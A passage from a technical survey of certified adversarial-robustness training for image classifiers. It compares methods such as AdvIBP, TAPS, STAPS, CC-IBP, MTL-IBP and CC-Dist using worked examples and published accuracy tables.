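To compare speed fairly, De Palma and colleagues rewrote COLT in the same software as IBP-R, which made COLT four to six times faster. IBP-R still trained faster at 2/255, taking 2.6 hours compared with 8.5 for COLT. Its average certified accuracy there was 61.97%, compared with 61.88% for the COLT networks they retrained. They think those networks scored higher than COLT's published 60.5% because of their verifier.

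### AdvIBP: reconciling two gradients

The worst-case loss lies between the adversarial loss and the IBP loss, so reducing both should reduce it too. *Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness* (Fan and Li, 2020) bases its method, AdvIBP, on this idea. For each batch, AdvIBP computes the gradient $g_{\text{adv}}$ of the loss under a one-step attack and the gradient $g_{\text{IBP}}$ of the IBP loss over the full perturbation set.

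If the angle between the gradients is less than 90 degrees, AdvIBP follows the line that bisects it. Otherwise the two losses conflict, and one of them takes priority. When this is the adversarial loss, the update uses

$$g = g_{\text{adv}} - \frac{g_{\text{adv}} \cdot g_{\text{IBP}}}{\lVert g_{\text{IBP}} \rVert^2}\; g_{\text{IBP}} .$$

For example, if $g_{\text{adv}} = (1, 0)$ and $g_{\text{IBP}} = (-1, 1)$, then $g = (0.5, 0.5)$, which is at right angles to $g_{\text{IBP}}$. A small step against $g$ lowers the adversarial loss and leaves the IBP loss almost unchanged.

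Which loss takes priority depends on the strength of the attack. Fan and Li use the gradient at the attack point to estimate how much further the loss could rise inside the box. If the estimate is small, the attack is considered strong and the adversarial loss takes priority. The standard for a strong attack becomes stricter during training, so in later epochs the IBP loss takes priority in most conflicts. To avoid bias, AdvIBP computes the weights of the two gradients from running averages over earlier batches.

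Compared with simply adding the two losses, the method reduced the share of pictures that IBP failed to certify by 9.1% to 31.9%. But Fan and Li gave both losses a weight of 1 in that comparison, so another fixed mixture might do as well. MTL-IBP later simplified the approach to a fixed mixture.

AdvIBP trains on the full IBP loss and keeps much of IBP's over-regularisation. At 8/255, its largest network reached 47.14% clean and 33.43% certified accuracy, slightly better than CROWN-IBP with the same architecture. At 2/255, it reached only 59.39% clean and 48.34% certified accuracy, well behind CROWN-IBP. Fan and Li certified with IBP alone. A better verifier could not have closed the gap in certified accuracy at 2/255, because attacks lowered the network's accuracy to 53.03%, which is below CROWN-IBP's certified accuracy.

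### TAPS: intervals first, then an attack

TAPS (Training via Adversarial Propagation through Subnetworks), the method that Mao and colleagues propose, splits the network into two parts and trains them together:

1. Propagate the full perturbation set through the first part with IBP, which gives a box around the possible hidden values.
2. For each wrong class, run PGD inside this box to find the hidden values that give the second part its lowest margin.
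3. Compute the cross-entropy from these margins. This is the TAPS loss.
4. Update the weights of both parts.

Interval bounds overestimate the damage a perturbation can do, and attacks underestimate it. To see how the two errors combine, let $m^*$ be the smallest margin over the real perturbation set and $m_{\text{box}}$ the smallest margin over the box of hidden values. The box contains every real hidden value and some impossible ones, so $m_{\text{box}} \le m^*$. The attack searches the box imperfectly and returns some $m_{\text{TAPS}} \ge m_{\text{box}}$. The total error is

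$$m_{\text{TAPS}} - m^* = \underbrace{(m_{\text{TAPS}} - m_{\text{box}})}_{\text{attack falls short}} - \underbrace{(m^* - m_{\text{box}})}_{\text{box too large}} .$$

Neither bracket can be negative, so each offsets the other.

Suppose the two hidden units of the earlier example feed a second part that computes

$$m = 1 - \text{ReLU}(h_1 - h_2 - 0.6) - 1.5\,\text{ReLU}(0.6 - h_1 + h_2).$$

Without a perturbation, $h_1 - h_2$ is 0.6 and the margin is 1. The margin falls whether the difference grows or shrinks, but it falls faster when the difference shrinks. Allowed perturbations keep the difference between 0.2 and 1.0, while the IBP box around $h_1$ and $h_2$ allows anything from −0.2 to 1.4. An attack that starts with a difference above 0.6 will move towards the upper end and miss the lower minimum on the other side.

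| Estimate | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on the pixels, upper side | 0.6 | 0.438 |
| True worst case | 0.4 | 0.513 |
| TAPS, attack on the upper side | 0.2 | 0.598 |
| TAPS, perfect attack | −0.2 | 0.798 |
| IBP throughout | −1.0 | 1.313 |

The oversized box lowers the estimate by 0.6, and the imperfect attack raises it by 0.4. IBP's estimate is much worse because it subtracts each ReLU's largest value, although the two ReLUs can never both be positive.

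TAPS also changes the pressure on the weights. If $x_1$ enters both hidden units with a weight $w$ near 1, the true minimum does not depend on $w$, but the IBP bound is $-w$ and the TAPS estimate on the upper side is $0.6 - 0.4w$. Training with either method therefore favours a smaller $w$ with no gain in robustness, but the effect is much weaker with TAPS.

The errors are not guaranteed to cancel this well. If the attack is perfect, nothing offsets the box's overestimate, and the attack's underestimate likewise remains if the box is exact. On MNIST with a small network, however, the average error of TAPS was about a fifth of SABR's, which was about a sixth of IBP's.

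### The gradient connector

To train the first part, one has to know how the attack point would move if the box changed. Nothing in the attack provides this derivative. Mao and colleagues define a substitute, the gradient connector. For a hidden neuron with the range $[l, u]$ and the value $\hat z$ at the attack point, they set

$$\frac{\partial \hat z}{\partial l} = \max\Bigl(0,\ 1 - \frac{\hat z - l}{c\,(u - l)}\Bigr),$$

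with the mirror image for $u$. The constant $c$ determines how close the attack point must be to an end of the range for that end to receive a gradient.

If the range is [0.9, 1.7] and the attack point is 1.1, a quarter of the way up, then with $c = 0.5$ the lower end receives half of the gradient and the upper end none. As $c$ approaches 0, only a point exactly at an end passes on a gradient, so neither end would receive any here. With $c = 1$, the lower end receives three quarters and the upper end one quarter, even though the attack point is far from the upper end. Mao and colleagues use $c = 0.5$ as a compromise, and in their tests the networks trained with this value also resisted the hidden attacks best.

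The connector treats each neuron separately, as if changing one neuron's range did not affect where the attack ends for the others. This is true of a single-step attack, apart from its random starting point, but is an approximation for longer attacks.

In the example, the attack ends with $h_1$ at the top of its range and $h_2$ at the bottom. The connector passes gradients only to those two ends, whereas the IBP bound depends on all four. So the first part learns to narrow its box only where the attack found a weakness. COLT has no such connection, so it has to freeze layers.

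### Keeping the network certifiable

PGD normally searches for a single point with a high cross-entropy. The network can classify this point correctly even if it misclassifies other points in the box, because cross-entropy depends on all classes and may not be highest where the margin to one particular class is lowest. TAPS therefore attacks each class separately. On MNIST at $\epsilon = 0.3$, with one ReLU layer in the second part of the network, training with a single attack collapsed to 31.47% clean accuracy, while separate attacks gave 97.94% clean and 93.62% certified accuracy. The attacks do not have to be strong, since even one step gave 93.36% certified accuracy, compared with 93.15% from IBP training.

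Training on the TAPS loss alone produces networks that resist attacks but defeat the verifier. In the same MNIST setting, such a network withstood attacks on 94.5% of the pictures tested, but MN-BaB certified only 17.5%, after an average of 817 seconds per picture. Mao and colleagues therefore multiply the TAPS loss by the IBP loss, so that the product is small if either loss is. They also give the TAPS gradient five times its normal relative weight:

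$$g = \tfrac{5}{3}\,L_{\text{IBP}}\,\nabla L_{\text{TAPS}} + \tfrac{1}{3}\,L_{\text{TAPS}}\,\nabla L_{\text{IBP}} .$$

This ratio gave the highest certified accuracy on MNIST. With a ratio of 20, clean accuracy rose to 98.75% but certified accuracy fell to 82.67%. While $\epsilon$ is still growing, training uses the IBP loss without TAPS.

### Where to split the network

When the split moves towards the input, the attack covers more layers and IBP fewer, which weakens the regularisation. Mao and colleagues trained CNN7 on CIFAR-10 with every possible split, including the one with no ReLU layers in the attacked part, which is the same as IBP training.

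| ReLU layers under attack | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | By IBP alone, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.27% | 56.14% | 53.54% | 48.15% | 34.60% |
| 1 | 70.10% | 57.48% | 41.86% | 49.76% | 35.10% |
| 3 | 71.88% | 58.23% | 34.41% | 48.76% | 33.12% |
| 5 | 75.09% | 61.56% | 24.36% | 50.20% | 33.72% |
| 6 | 75.40% | 61.11% | 24.90% | 51.03% | 34.44% |

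At 2/255, moving the split towards the input raises clean accuracy by up to eight percentage points and certified accuracy by more than five. As with SABR, the gain in certified accuracy depends on branch-and-bound.

At 8/255, TAPS works best when it attacks only one ReLU layer, and training with any other split certifies fewer pictures than IBP training. Optimisation seems to be part of the problem. One can compute the TAPS estimate with a split other than the one used in training, and for each split, the network trained with it should do best. At 8/255, however, the network trained with one ReLU layer under attack did best on every split, so training with the other splits missed better weights.

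The gain from TAPS at this radius may not be real. TAPS averaged 34.57% certified accuracy over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.46 points, while the single IBP run in the table reached 34.60%.

### STAPS

TAPS propagates the full perturbation set through the first part of the network, so it reduces over-regularisation only in the later layers. SABR shrinks the box in every layer, but the box still grows with depth, and a ratio that suits the early layers can leave too much regularisation in the later ones. STAPS combines the two methods. It finds an attack point in the input, propagates SABR's small box around that point through the first part, and then searches the resulting box for an attack on the second part. The IBP loss in the product also uses the small box.

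On CIFAR-10, STAPS uses the same subselection ratios as SABR and attacks one ReLU layer. Its published accuracy at radius 2/255 is 79.76% clean and 62.98% certified, compared with 79.24% and 62.84% for SABR. The certified results differ by only 14 images out of 10,000, and STAPS averaged 62.72% over three runs, so the two methods perform about equally at this radius. STAPS has its clearest advantage on TinyImageNet, where it raised certified accuracy from SABR's 20.46% to 22.16%, though training that network took ten days.

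### Published results and training times

These are the CIFAR-10 results that each group published for its own method, with training times in hours on one GPU:

| Method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 | Hours, 2/255 | Hours, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLT | 78.4% | 60.5% | 51.7% | 27.5% | 8.5 | 2.9 |
| IBP-R | 78.19% | 61.97% | 51.43% | 27.87% | 2.6 | 1.6 |
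| AdvIBP | 59.39% | 48.34% | 47.14% | 33.43% | – | – |
| TAPS | 75.09% | 61.56% | 49.76% | 35.10% | 39.2 | 7.5 |
| STAPS | 79.76% | 62.98% | 52.82% | 34.65% | 13.2 | 13.5 |

The times for COLT are from the faster version by De Palma and colleagues. COLT and IBP-R used networks with about 2.1 million weights, roughly an eighth the size of CNN7, and the GPUs differed, so the times are only roughly comparable. TAPS takes much longer at 2/255 than at 8/255 because the attacks pass through five ReLU layers instead of one. Certifying the STAPS networks took longer still, about 111 hours at 2/255 and 22 hours at 8/255.

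### Why COLT and IBP-R fall behind at 8/255

COLT and IBP-R stay closest to adversarial training, and their certified accuracy at 8/255 is about seven points below that of TAPS and STAPS. De Palma and colleagues point out that the competing methods used much larger networks, and conjecture that IBP-R would match them at equal size. But size cannot be the whole explanation, because in the earlier comparison of propagation tightness, IBP training gave a four-layer network 31.0% certified accuracy at 8/255, three points more than IBP-R.

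The more important reason is that weaker regularisation adds little robustness at 8/255, which also limits SABR there. At 2/255, IBP-R withstands attacks on 66.39% of pictures, about 15 points more than the 51.3% that IBP training certified for a similarly small network. The verifier leaves about 4.4% of the test set undecided for IBP-R, so most of that gain remains. At 8/255, IBP-R withstands attacks on 31.89% of pictures, less than one point more than IBP training certifies. The verifier again leaves about 4% undecided, so IBP-R certifies fewer pictures than IBP training.

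Proofs also become harder at the larger radius. De Palma and colleagues verified IBP-R networks on those of the first 500 test pictures that the networks classified correctly without perturbation. Verification timed out on 5.7% of these pictures at 2/255 and 12.6% at 8/255, even though the area penalty was 50 times as heavy at 8/255. At 8/255, TAPS and STAPS do better with settings close to IBP training, in which both attack only the last ReLU layer and the box in STAPS has 70% of the full radius.

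## Does a more accurate estimate of the worst-case loss give a better network?

SABR and TAPS are both based on the belief that training works best when the training loss is close to the true worst-case loss. On small MNIST networks, both methods estimated the worst-case loss more accurately than IBP.

De Palma and colleagues proposed another hypothesis, that these methods succeed because a single coefficient moves the loss continuously from the adversarial loss to the IBP loss. They call such losses expressive. One can tune the coefficient until the trained network has a good trade-off between clean and certified accuracy, whether or not the loss at that setting accurately estimates the worst-case loss.

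### Three simple expressive losses

Let $L_{\text{adv}}$ be the adversarial loss and $L_{\text{IBP}}$ the IBP loss for the full perturbation set. A family of losses $L_\alpha$, with an over-approximation coefficient $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, is expressive if it meets these conditions:

- $L_{\text{adv}} \le L_\alpha \le L_{\text{IBP}}$ for every $\alpha$.
- $L_\alpha$ changes continuously with $\alpha$ and never falls as $\alpha$ rises.
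- $L_0 = L_{\text{adv}}$ and $L_1 = L_{\text{IBP}}$.

(This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the slopes in α-CROWN.) SABR is expressive, with the subselection ratio $\lambda$ as the coefficient. The blend that Gowal and colleagues used is not expressive, because one end of it is the clean loss. IBP-R is not expressive either, because increasing the area penalty never turns its loss into the IBP loss.

To test the hypothesis, De Palma and colleagues built three expressive losses that make no attempt to enclose the worst point. Each one runs an attack, computes interval bounds for the whole perturbation set, and takes a weighted average. CC-IBP (for "convex combination") averages the margins:

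$$L_{\text{CC}} = \ln\Bigl(1 + \sum_{i \ne y} e^{-[(1-\alpha)\, m_i(x_{\text{adv}}) + \alpha\, \underline{m}_i]}\Bigr).$$

MTL-IBP, named after multi-task learning, averages the losses, and Exp-IBP averages their logarithms:

$$L_{\text{MTL}} = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{adv}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}, \qquad L_{\text{Exp}} = L_{\text{adv}}^{\,1-\alpha}\; L_{\text{IBP}}^{\,\alpha}.$$

In the two-input example, the attack finds a margin of 0.2 and IBP guarantees a margin of at least −0.2. The corresponding losses are 0.598 and 0.798. With $\alpha = 0.5$, MTL-IBP averages these losses to get 0.698, CC-IBP uses a margin of 0 and gets 0.693, and Exp-IBP gets 0.691. For the same $\alpha$, the MTL-IBP loss is never lower than the other two. CC-IBP gives the same loss here as SABR with $\lambda = \alpha$, because both ReLUs stay on and the excess in the bound shrinks in proportion to the box.

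The attack in this example finds the true worst case, so only $\alpha = 0$ would make these losses accurate. In the earlier example with one input, however, the attack moves in the wrong direction and finds a margin of 0.5, while the true minimum is −0.5. The IBP lower bound is −1, so CC-IBP is exact at $\alpha = 2/3$. No single coefficient is accurate for both examples, and on a real dataset a loss of this kind can at best be accurate on average.

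The second example also shows how the new losses differ from SABR. With $\lambda = 0.25$, SABR's loss is only 0.474, the same as the adversarial loss. With $\alpha = 0.25$, CC-IBP gives 0.633, MTL-IBP 0.684 and Exp-IBP 0.612. These are well below the true worst-case loss of 0.974, but higher than SABR's loss because their interval bounds also cover the side that SABR's small box missed.

### The same coefficient means different things

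The effect of a given $\alpha$ on the IBP bound depends on the method. Suppose a two-class network withstands an attack with a margin of 5, while IBP guarantees only a margin of −5, and let $\alpha = 0.01$. With CC-IBP, a gradient step pushes on the IBP bound $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$, or about 0.01, times as strongly as on the attacked margin. With MTL-IBP the ratio is 1.5, because the adversarial loss is almost zero and hardly contributes to the gradient. With Exp-IBP, which divides each gradient by its loss, the ratio is only 0.002.

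The coefficients that De Palma and colleagues chose for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 fit this order. They used 0.004 for MTL-IBP, 0.01 for CC-IBP and 0.095 for Exp-IBP. At this radius, Exp-IBP also gave good results only with coefficients in a narrow range around 0.1.

Even a weight of 1% on the bound can matter, because the interval bounds are very loose on networks trained at small radii. If IBP's lower bound on the margin is −100 for some picture, a weight of 0.01 lowers CC-IBP's mixed margin by about 1.

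### Similar results from different losses

De Palma and colleagues trained CNN7 with each loss, using the initial weights and ramp-up penalties of Shi and colleagues, and certified the networks with OVAL. The table includes SABR as first published and as De Palma and colleagues later retuned it.

| Training | Clean, CIFAR-10 2/255 | Certified | Clean, CIFAR-10 8/255 | Certified | Clean, TinyImageNet 1/255 | Certified |
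|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-IBP | 80.09% | 63.78% | 53.71% | 35.27% | 38.61% | 26.39% |
| MTL-IBP | 80.11% | 63.24% | 53.35% | 35.44% | 37.56% | 26.09% |
| Exp-IBP | 80.61% | 61.65% | 53.97% | 35.04% | 38.71% | 26.18% |
| SABR, published | 79.24% | 62.84% | 52.38% | 35.13% | 28.85% | 20.46% |
| SABR, retuned | 79.69% | 63.33% | 57.23% | 33.47% | 38.68% | 25.85% |

On TinyImageNet, the new losses at first beat SABR by about 10 percentage points in clean accuracy and 6 points in certified accuracy, but retuning SABR removed nearly all of this lead. For the retuning, De Palma and colleagues reduced $\lambda$ from the 0.4 used by Müller and colleagues to 0.01, which makes the box 40 times smaller, and penalised large weights 50 times as heavily.

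The same thing happened on ImageNet images downscaled to 64 × 64 pixels, at 1/255. CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and retuned SABR certified between 11.87% and 12.39% of images, compared with 9.54% for the best earlier method. Exp-IBP reached 13.30%, but the comparison favours it because it constrains the network less than the other losses do at the same $\alpha$. To save verification time, De Palma and colleagues ran branch-and-bound only on networks trained with $\alpha$ of at least 0.05.

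At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the differences between the three new losses are too small to distinguish from variation between runs. Over four runs of CC-IBP, certified accuracy ranged from 34.73% to 35.34%. All these results, except those for the retuned SABR networks for CIFAR-10, come from settings tuned on the evaluation images.

The adversarial attack that the losses share does matter. When De Palma and colleagues replaced $x_{\text{adv}}$ with the clean image, CC-IBP's certified accuracy at 2/255 fell to 38.80%, even though they had raised $\alpha$ to make verification easier. The quality of the attack matters much less. At 2/255, a single-step attack gave 62.94% and an eight-step attack gave 63.78%, while at 8/255 the single step did slightly better. Training on one graphics card took about five hours with eight steps and about three with one.

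MTL-IBP, which combines the two losses with a fixed weight, did better on every benchmark than AdvIBP, which reconciles their gradients at each step. Fan and Li had tried an equal mixture of the losses as a baseline for AdvIBP, using a layer-by-layer procedure like COLT's, and IBP certified only 26.22% of pictures at 8/255. With the same equal weights, MTL-IBP reached about 34.6%, also certified with IBP. De Palma and colleagues attribute the difference to Fan and Li's layer-by-layer training and to their own use of Shi and colleagues' initialisation and penalties.

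### Choosing α for the radius and the verifier

Raising $\alpha$ has much the same effect as raising SABR's $\lambda$, and the best value again depends on the verifier. A less precise verifier needs a larger $\alpha$, because the network itself must then have tighter bounds.

The choice of verifier matters most at 2/255, where interval bounds alone certified none of the test images for the CC-IBP network. Taking the better of CROWN and IBP on each image certified 52.37%, and branch-and-bound raised this to 63.78%. With $\alpha = 0.01$, training need not tighten the bounds much, because the verifier can do most of the tightening afterwards.

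At 8/255, De Palma and colleagues found the best trade-offs near $\alpha = 0.5$ for all three losses. Branch-and-bound is less effective at this radius, so the network has to be easier to verify. For the CC-IBP network, IBP certified 34.02% of images, CROWN certified no more, and branch-and-bound reached only 35.27%.

### Comparing the loss with branch-and-bound

If a more accurate estimate of the worst-case loss gave a better network, the best $\alpha$ would be the one that brings the training loss closest to the worst-case loss. De Palma and colleagues tested this for CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and SABR. They set aside the last fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained CNN7 on the rest, with five values of $\alpha$ at each radius.

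They used the loss from branch-and-bound as a substitute for the exact worst-case loss. They ran the verifier for 15 seconds on each margin for 100 of the held-out images. The verifier kept improving the bound even after proving the margin positive, because a proof alone would not give an accurate loss. For each network, they then measured the average difference between the training loss and the branch-and-bound loss.

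The best network here is the one with the lowest sum of clean loss and branch-and-bound loss. The best networks came from training losses that overestimated the branch-and-bound loss at 2/255 and underestimated it at 8/255.

De Palma and colleagues then retrained with the selected coefficients on all the training images and measured accuracy on the test set:

| Loss | $\epsilon$ | $\alpha$ with the lowest sum of losses | Clean | Certified | $\alpha$ with the most accurate loss | Clean | Certified |
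|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-IBP | 2/255 | 0.01 | 79.95% | 63.70% | 0.003 | 81.93% | 61.12% |
| MTL-IBP | 2/255 | 0.007 | 79.26% | 63.33% | 0.003 | 79.86% | 62.43% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 0.01 | 79.69% | 63.33% | 0.003 | 81.48% | 60.01% |
| CC-IBP | 8/255 | 0.5 | 53.62% | 35.11% | 0.7 | 51.45% | 35.29% |
| MTL-IBP | 8/255 | 0.3 | 57.15% | 33.84% | 0.3 | 57.15% | 33.84% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 0.4 | 57.23% | 33.47% | 0.7 | 51.95% | 35.01% |

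At 2/255, choosing the most accurate loss lowers certified accuracy by 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points, so simply matching the worst-case loss does not certify as many pictures as possible. This holds even though the branch-and-bound loss is an imperfect substitute for the true worst-case loss. Branch-and-bound never gives a loss below the true worst case, so a training loss that overestimates the branch-and-bound loss also overestimates the true one.

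The same reasoning does not work at 8/255. A training loss below the branch-and-bound loss could still equal or exceed the true worst-case loss, so the better networks may have had the more accurate loss. The MTL-IBP results don't help decide this, because both criteria selected the same coefficient, which was also the smallest one tested.

Which network is best also depends on how clean and certified accuracy are weighted. In the five rows where the two criteria disagree, one network has higher clean accuracy and the other has higher certified accuracy. At 8/255, the most accurate loss gave slightly more certified accuracy for CC-IBP and 1.5 points more for SABR. De Palma and colleagues give clean and certified performance equal weight, so they prefer the other networks. Different weights could favour the most accurate loss.

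Changing $\alpha$ changes both how accurate the loss is and how strongly training tightens the bounds. The experiment shows that accuracy is a poor guide for choosing $\alpha$ within one family of losses. It can't show whether a new loss that was more accurate on each picture, but tightened the bounds just as strongly, would train a better network.

The accuracy of the estimate is probably a poor guide to the quality of the network. Gradient descent uses only the slope of the loss, so an estimate that is too high by the same amount everywhere would train the same network as a perfect one. The true worst-case loss also doesn't reward a network for being easy to verify, so a network could minimise it and still be impossible for any verifier to certify, as adversarially trained networks tend to be. At 2/255, some overestimation probably helps because it pushes the network towards bounds that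 branch-and-bound can tighten within the time limit.

One detail of the training at 2/255 is hard to reconcile with the original explanation of SABR. De Palma and colleagues ran the training attack in a larger box of radius 4.2/255, as IBP-R had done. SABR's small box can then lie entirely outside the perturbation set and miss the set's worst point. The network still had slightly higher clean and certified accuracy than the published one. But an attack from outside the set can produce a loss above the IBP loss for the set, which the definition of an expressive loss does not allow. The experiments at this radius therefore support tunable mixtures in general more than they support the exact definition.

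### CC-Dist: learning from an adversarially trained teacher

If a closer estimate of the worst-case loss does not give a better network, training may need a different kind of information. Adversarially trained networks have much higher clean accuracy than certifiably robust ones, so their internal features might be worth copying. In February 2026, De Palma tried this with knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce values computed by a teacher network.

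The method, CC-Dist, first trains a CNN7 teacher with a ten-step PGD attack. The student has the same architecture and trains on the CC-IBP loss plus a term that pulls its features towards the teacher's. The features are the outputs of the last hidden layer, 512 numbers in most of the experiments. Let $h(x')$ be the student's features on an altered picture and $t$ the teacher's features on the original one. Ideally, the student would minimise the largest distance that an allowed perturbation can cause,

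$$\max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} \lVert h(x') - t \rVert^2 .$$

This maximum is as impractical to compute as the worst-case loss, and De Palma treats it in the same way. The features at the attack point give a lower bound, and interval bounds $[\underline{h}, \overline{h}]$ on the features give an upper one. CC-Dist mixes the two with the same $\alpha$ as in the CC-IBP loss. For each feature $j$, it forms a range with the ends

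$$a_j = (1-\alpha)\,h_j(x_{\text{adv}}) + \alpha\,\underline{h}_j, \qquad b_j = (1-\alpha)\,h_j(x_{\text{adv}}) + \alpha\,\overline{h}_j,$$

and penalises whichever end is further from the teacher:

$$L_{\text{CC-Dist}} = L_{\text{CC}} + \frac{5}{w} \sum_{j=1}^{w} \max\bigl\{(a_j - t_j)^2,\ (b_j - t_j)^2\bigr\},$$

where $w$ is the number of features. Suppose a feature equals 1.0 at the attack point, has interval bounds of 0.4 and 1.8, and equals 1.2 in the teacher. With $\alpha = 0$, only the attacked value counts and the penalty is $0.2^2 = 0.04$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the range is [0.7, 1.4] and the penalty is $0.5^2 = 0.25$. With $\alpha = 1$, it is $0.8^2 = 0.64$. Passing the same mixed ranges through the last layer gives exactly the margins in the CC-IBP loss, so both terms act on the same quantities.

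De Palma trained six networks with each method and reports these averages:

| Dataset | $\epsilon$ | CC-IBP clean | CC-Dist clean | CC-IBP certified | CC-Dist certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 79.83% | 81.59% | 63.51% | 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 54.13% | 55.18% | 34.89% | 35.05% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.31% | 43.86% | 26.45% | 27.61% |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 1/255 | 26.41% | 28.62% | 13.56% | 14.12% |

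Among these pairs, the two methods' 95% confidence intervals overlap only for certified accuracy at 8/255, where the difference could easily be chance. The comparison is fair to CC-IBP because De Palma ran it with the same code and retuned it on the two larger datasets. On TinyImageNet, a smaller $\alpha$ alone raised CC-IBP's clean accuracy from 38.61% to over 41%, and distillation then added about the same amount.

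Distillation also helped other losses at 2/255. It raised SABR's clean accuracy from 79.38% to 81.22% and MTL-IBP's from 79.87% to 81.69%, and their certified accuracy by 0.8 and 0.9 points respectively. At 8/255 it did not clearly improve either method.

The same experiments give some evidence against the expressivity hypothesis. IBP-R, which is not expressive, reached 41.10% clean and 25.95% certified accuracy on TinyImageNet without a teacher, and its confidence intervals overlap with those of CC-IBP. But on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, its certified accuracy was 60.84%, almost three points below CC-IBP, and at 8/255 its best published result is almost eight points behind. An expressive loss may therefore be unnecessary at small radii, where a little regularisation is enough, and more useful for a method that must work at every radius.

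### Which parts of CC-Dist matter

De Palma changed one part of the method at a time on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation radius of 2/255. He ran each variant once and retuned the weight of the distillation term for most of them.

| What the student copies | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (CC-IBP) | 79.51% | 63.50% |
| Features, mixed range (CC-Dist) | 81.55% | 64.60% |
| Features, at the attack point only | 81.74% | 64.22% |
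| Features, on the clean picture only | 81.52% | 64.50% |
| Features, interval bounds only | 79.84% | 63.93% |
| Margins instead of features | 80.61% | 63.65% |
| Features from one layer earlier | 80.84% | 63.11% |
| Features of an ordinarily trained teacher | 81.48% | 62.52% |

At the smaller radius, ordinary distillation on clean images does almost as well as the full method, and their certified accuracy differs by 0.1 percentage points. A distillation term that bounds the worst-case distance barely improves the student, although it worked well at 8/255. So at the smaller radius, getting closer to the worst case helps little in the distillation term too. De Palma still recommends the mixed range because it adapts to both radii without further choices.

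The teacher has to be robust. An ordinarily trained teacher gave the same clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy to 62.52%, a point below training with no teacher. However, a more robust teacher does not always give a better student. On TinyImageNet, De Palma also tried a deeper teacher, PreActResNet18. It had higher clean and adversarial accuracy than the CNN7 teacher, but its student's certified accuracy was 26.09% instead of 27.40%. The deeper teacher had trained for only 30 epochs, compared with 100 for the CNN7, so longer training might change this.

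### How much the student inherits

De Palma compared one student on each dataset with its teacher, measuring clean accuracy, accuracy under AutoAttack (a standard suite of strong attacks) and certified accuracy. Certified accuracy covers only the first 500 test images, because adversarially trained networks take so long to verify.

| Dataset | $\epsilon$ | Network | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified |
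|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Teacher | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Student | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Teacher | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Student | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Teacher | 47.18% | 34.17% | 17.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Student | 43.78% | 32.30% | 32.6% |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 1/255 | Teacher | 40.30% | 25.34% | 0.0% |
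| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 1/255 | Student | 28.17% | 17.87% | 5.6% |

On TinyImageNet, the student closes about 42% of the gap in clean accuracy between a CC-IBP network from the same experiments and the teacher. On CIFAR-10, it closes about 23% at 2/255 but only about 3% at 8/255. De Palma suggests that distillation works better when teacher and student are already similar, and that ReLU networks may have a fundamental limit at the larger radius. SortNet does not use ReLUs, and its certified accuracy at 8/255 is about five points higher.

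Higher accuracy came with slower verification. At 2/255, De Palma estimates that verifying the full CIFAR-10 test set would take about 30 hours for CC-Dist and 20 hours for CC-IBP. For the downscaled ImageNet images, the estimates are 14 days for CC-Dist and 9 days for CC-IBP. Training the teacher adds little time on CIFAR-10, but on TinyImageNet it makes total training almost 70% longer than for CC-IBP. De Palma, too, used the evaluation images to choose settings, including which teacher to use.

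### Do these losses help against strong attacks?

Expressive losses include adversarial training as a special case, so one can also tune them for resistance to attacks and ignore certification. In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) tried this against catastrophic overfitting, a known weakness of adversarial training with single-step attacks. Such training takes little compute, but the network can keep resisting the single-step attack while its accuracy under multi-step attacks falls to about 0%.

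In a PreActResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs with a plain single-step attack, the collapse came about halfway through training at a radius of 8/255, and by the third epoch at 24/255, a very large radius. Adding the IBP loss through MTL-IBP or Exp-IBP prevented it at both radii.

So did a cheaper penalty called ForwAbs, which skips the interval bounds. It starts with the width of the input box and multiplies by the absolute weights of each layer in turn:

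$$\bar\delta^{1} = 2\epsilon\,|W_1|\,\mathbf{1}, \qquad \bar\delta^{k} = |W_k|\,\bar\delta^{k-1}.$$

The training loss is then the adversarial loss plus a coefficient times the sum of the final widths. These are the widths the IBP ranges would have if no ReLU narrowed them. Computing them takes one pass through the network, whereas IBP takes about two.

Random noise added to the attack already prevents the collapse at smaller radii, so the more useful test is whether certified training helps when added to the noise. On CIFAR-10 at 20/255 and 24/255, where noise alone was not enough, all three methods gave clearly higher accuracy under AutoAttack. When tuned for AutoAttack, they outperformed adversarial training with five PGD steps at 24/255. The same settings greatly reduced robustness at 12/255, although separate tuning for that radius could avoid this.

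Results on other datasets were weaker. On CIFAR-100, the methods prevented the collapse at the largest radii but greatly reduced robustness below 24/255. ELLE, a penalty designed for adversarial training, was better at every radius. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, training with the noisy attack never collapsed. ForwAbs helped slightly and Exp-IBP hardly at all, while MTL-IBP made a collapse at 12/255 more likely.

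These deeper networks are an exception to the claim that the form of an expressive loss is unimportant. When De Palma and colleagues tuned for certification by IBP at 8/255, Exp-IBP certified almost 20% of the validation images and MTL-IBP practically none. They trained without ramp-up or the special initial weights, so the IBP loss could become enormous. If the adversarial loss is 1, the IBP loss is 10,000 and $\alpha = 0.1$, MTL-IBP gives a loss of about 1,001 and Exp-IBP gives 2.5. With MTL-IBP, either the loss is unstable or $\alpha$ is so small that the bounds hardly affect training. In CNN7 with the usual precautions, the bounds stay small enough for this difference to disappear.

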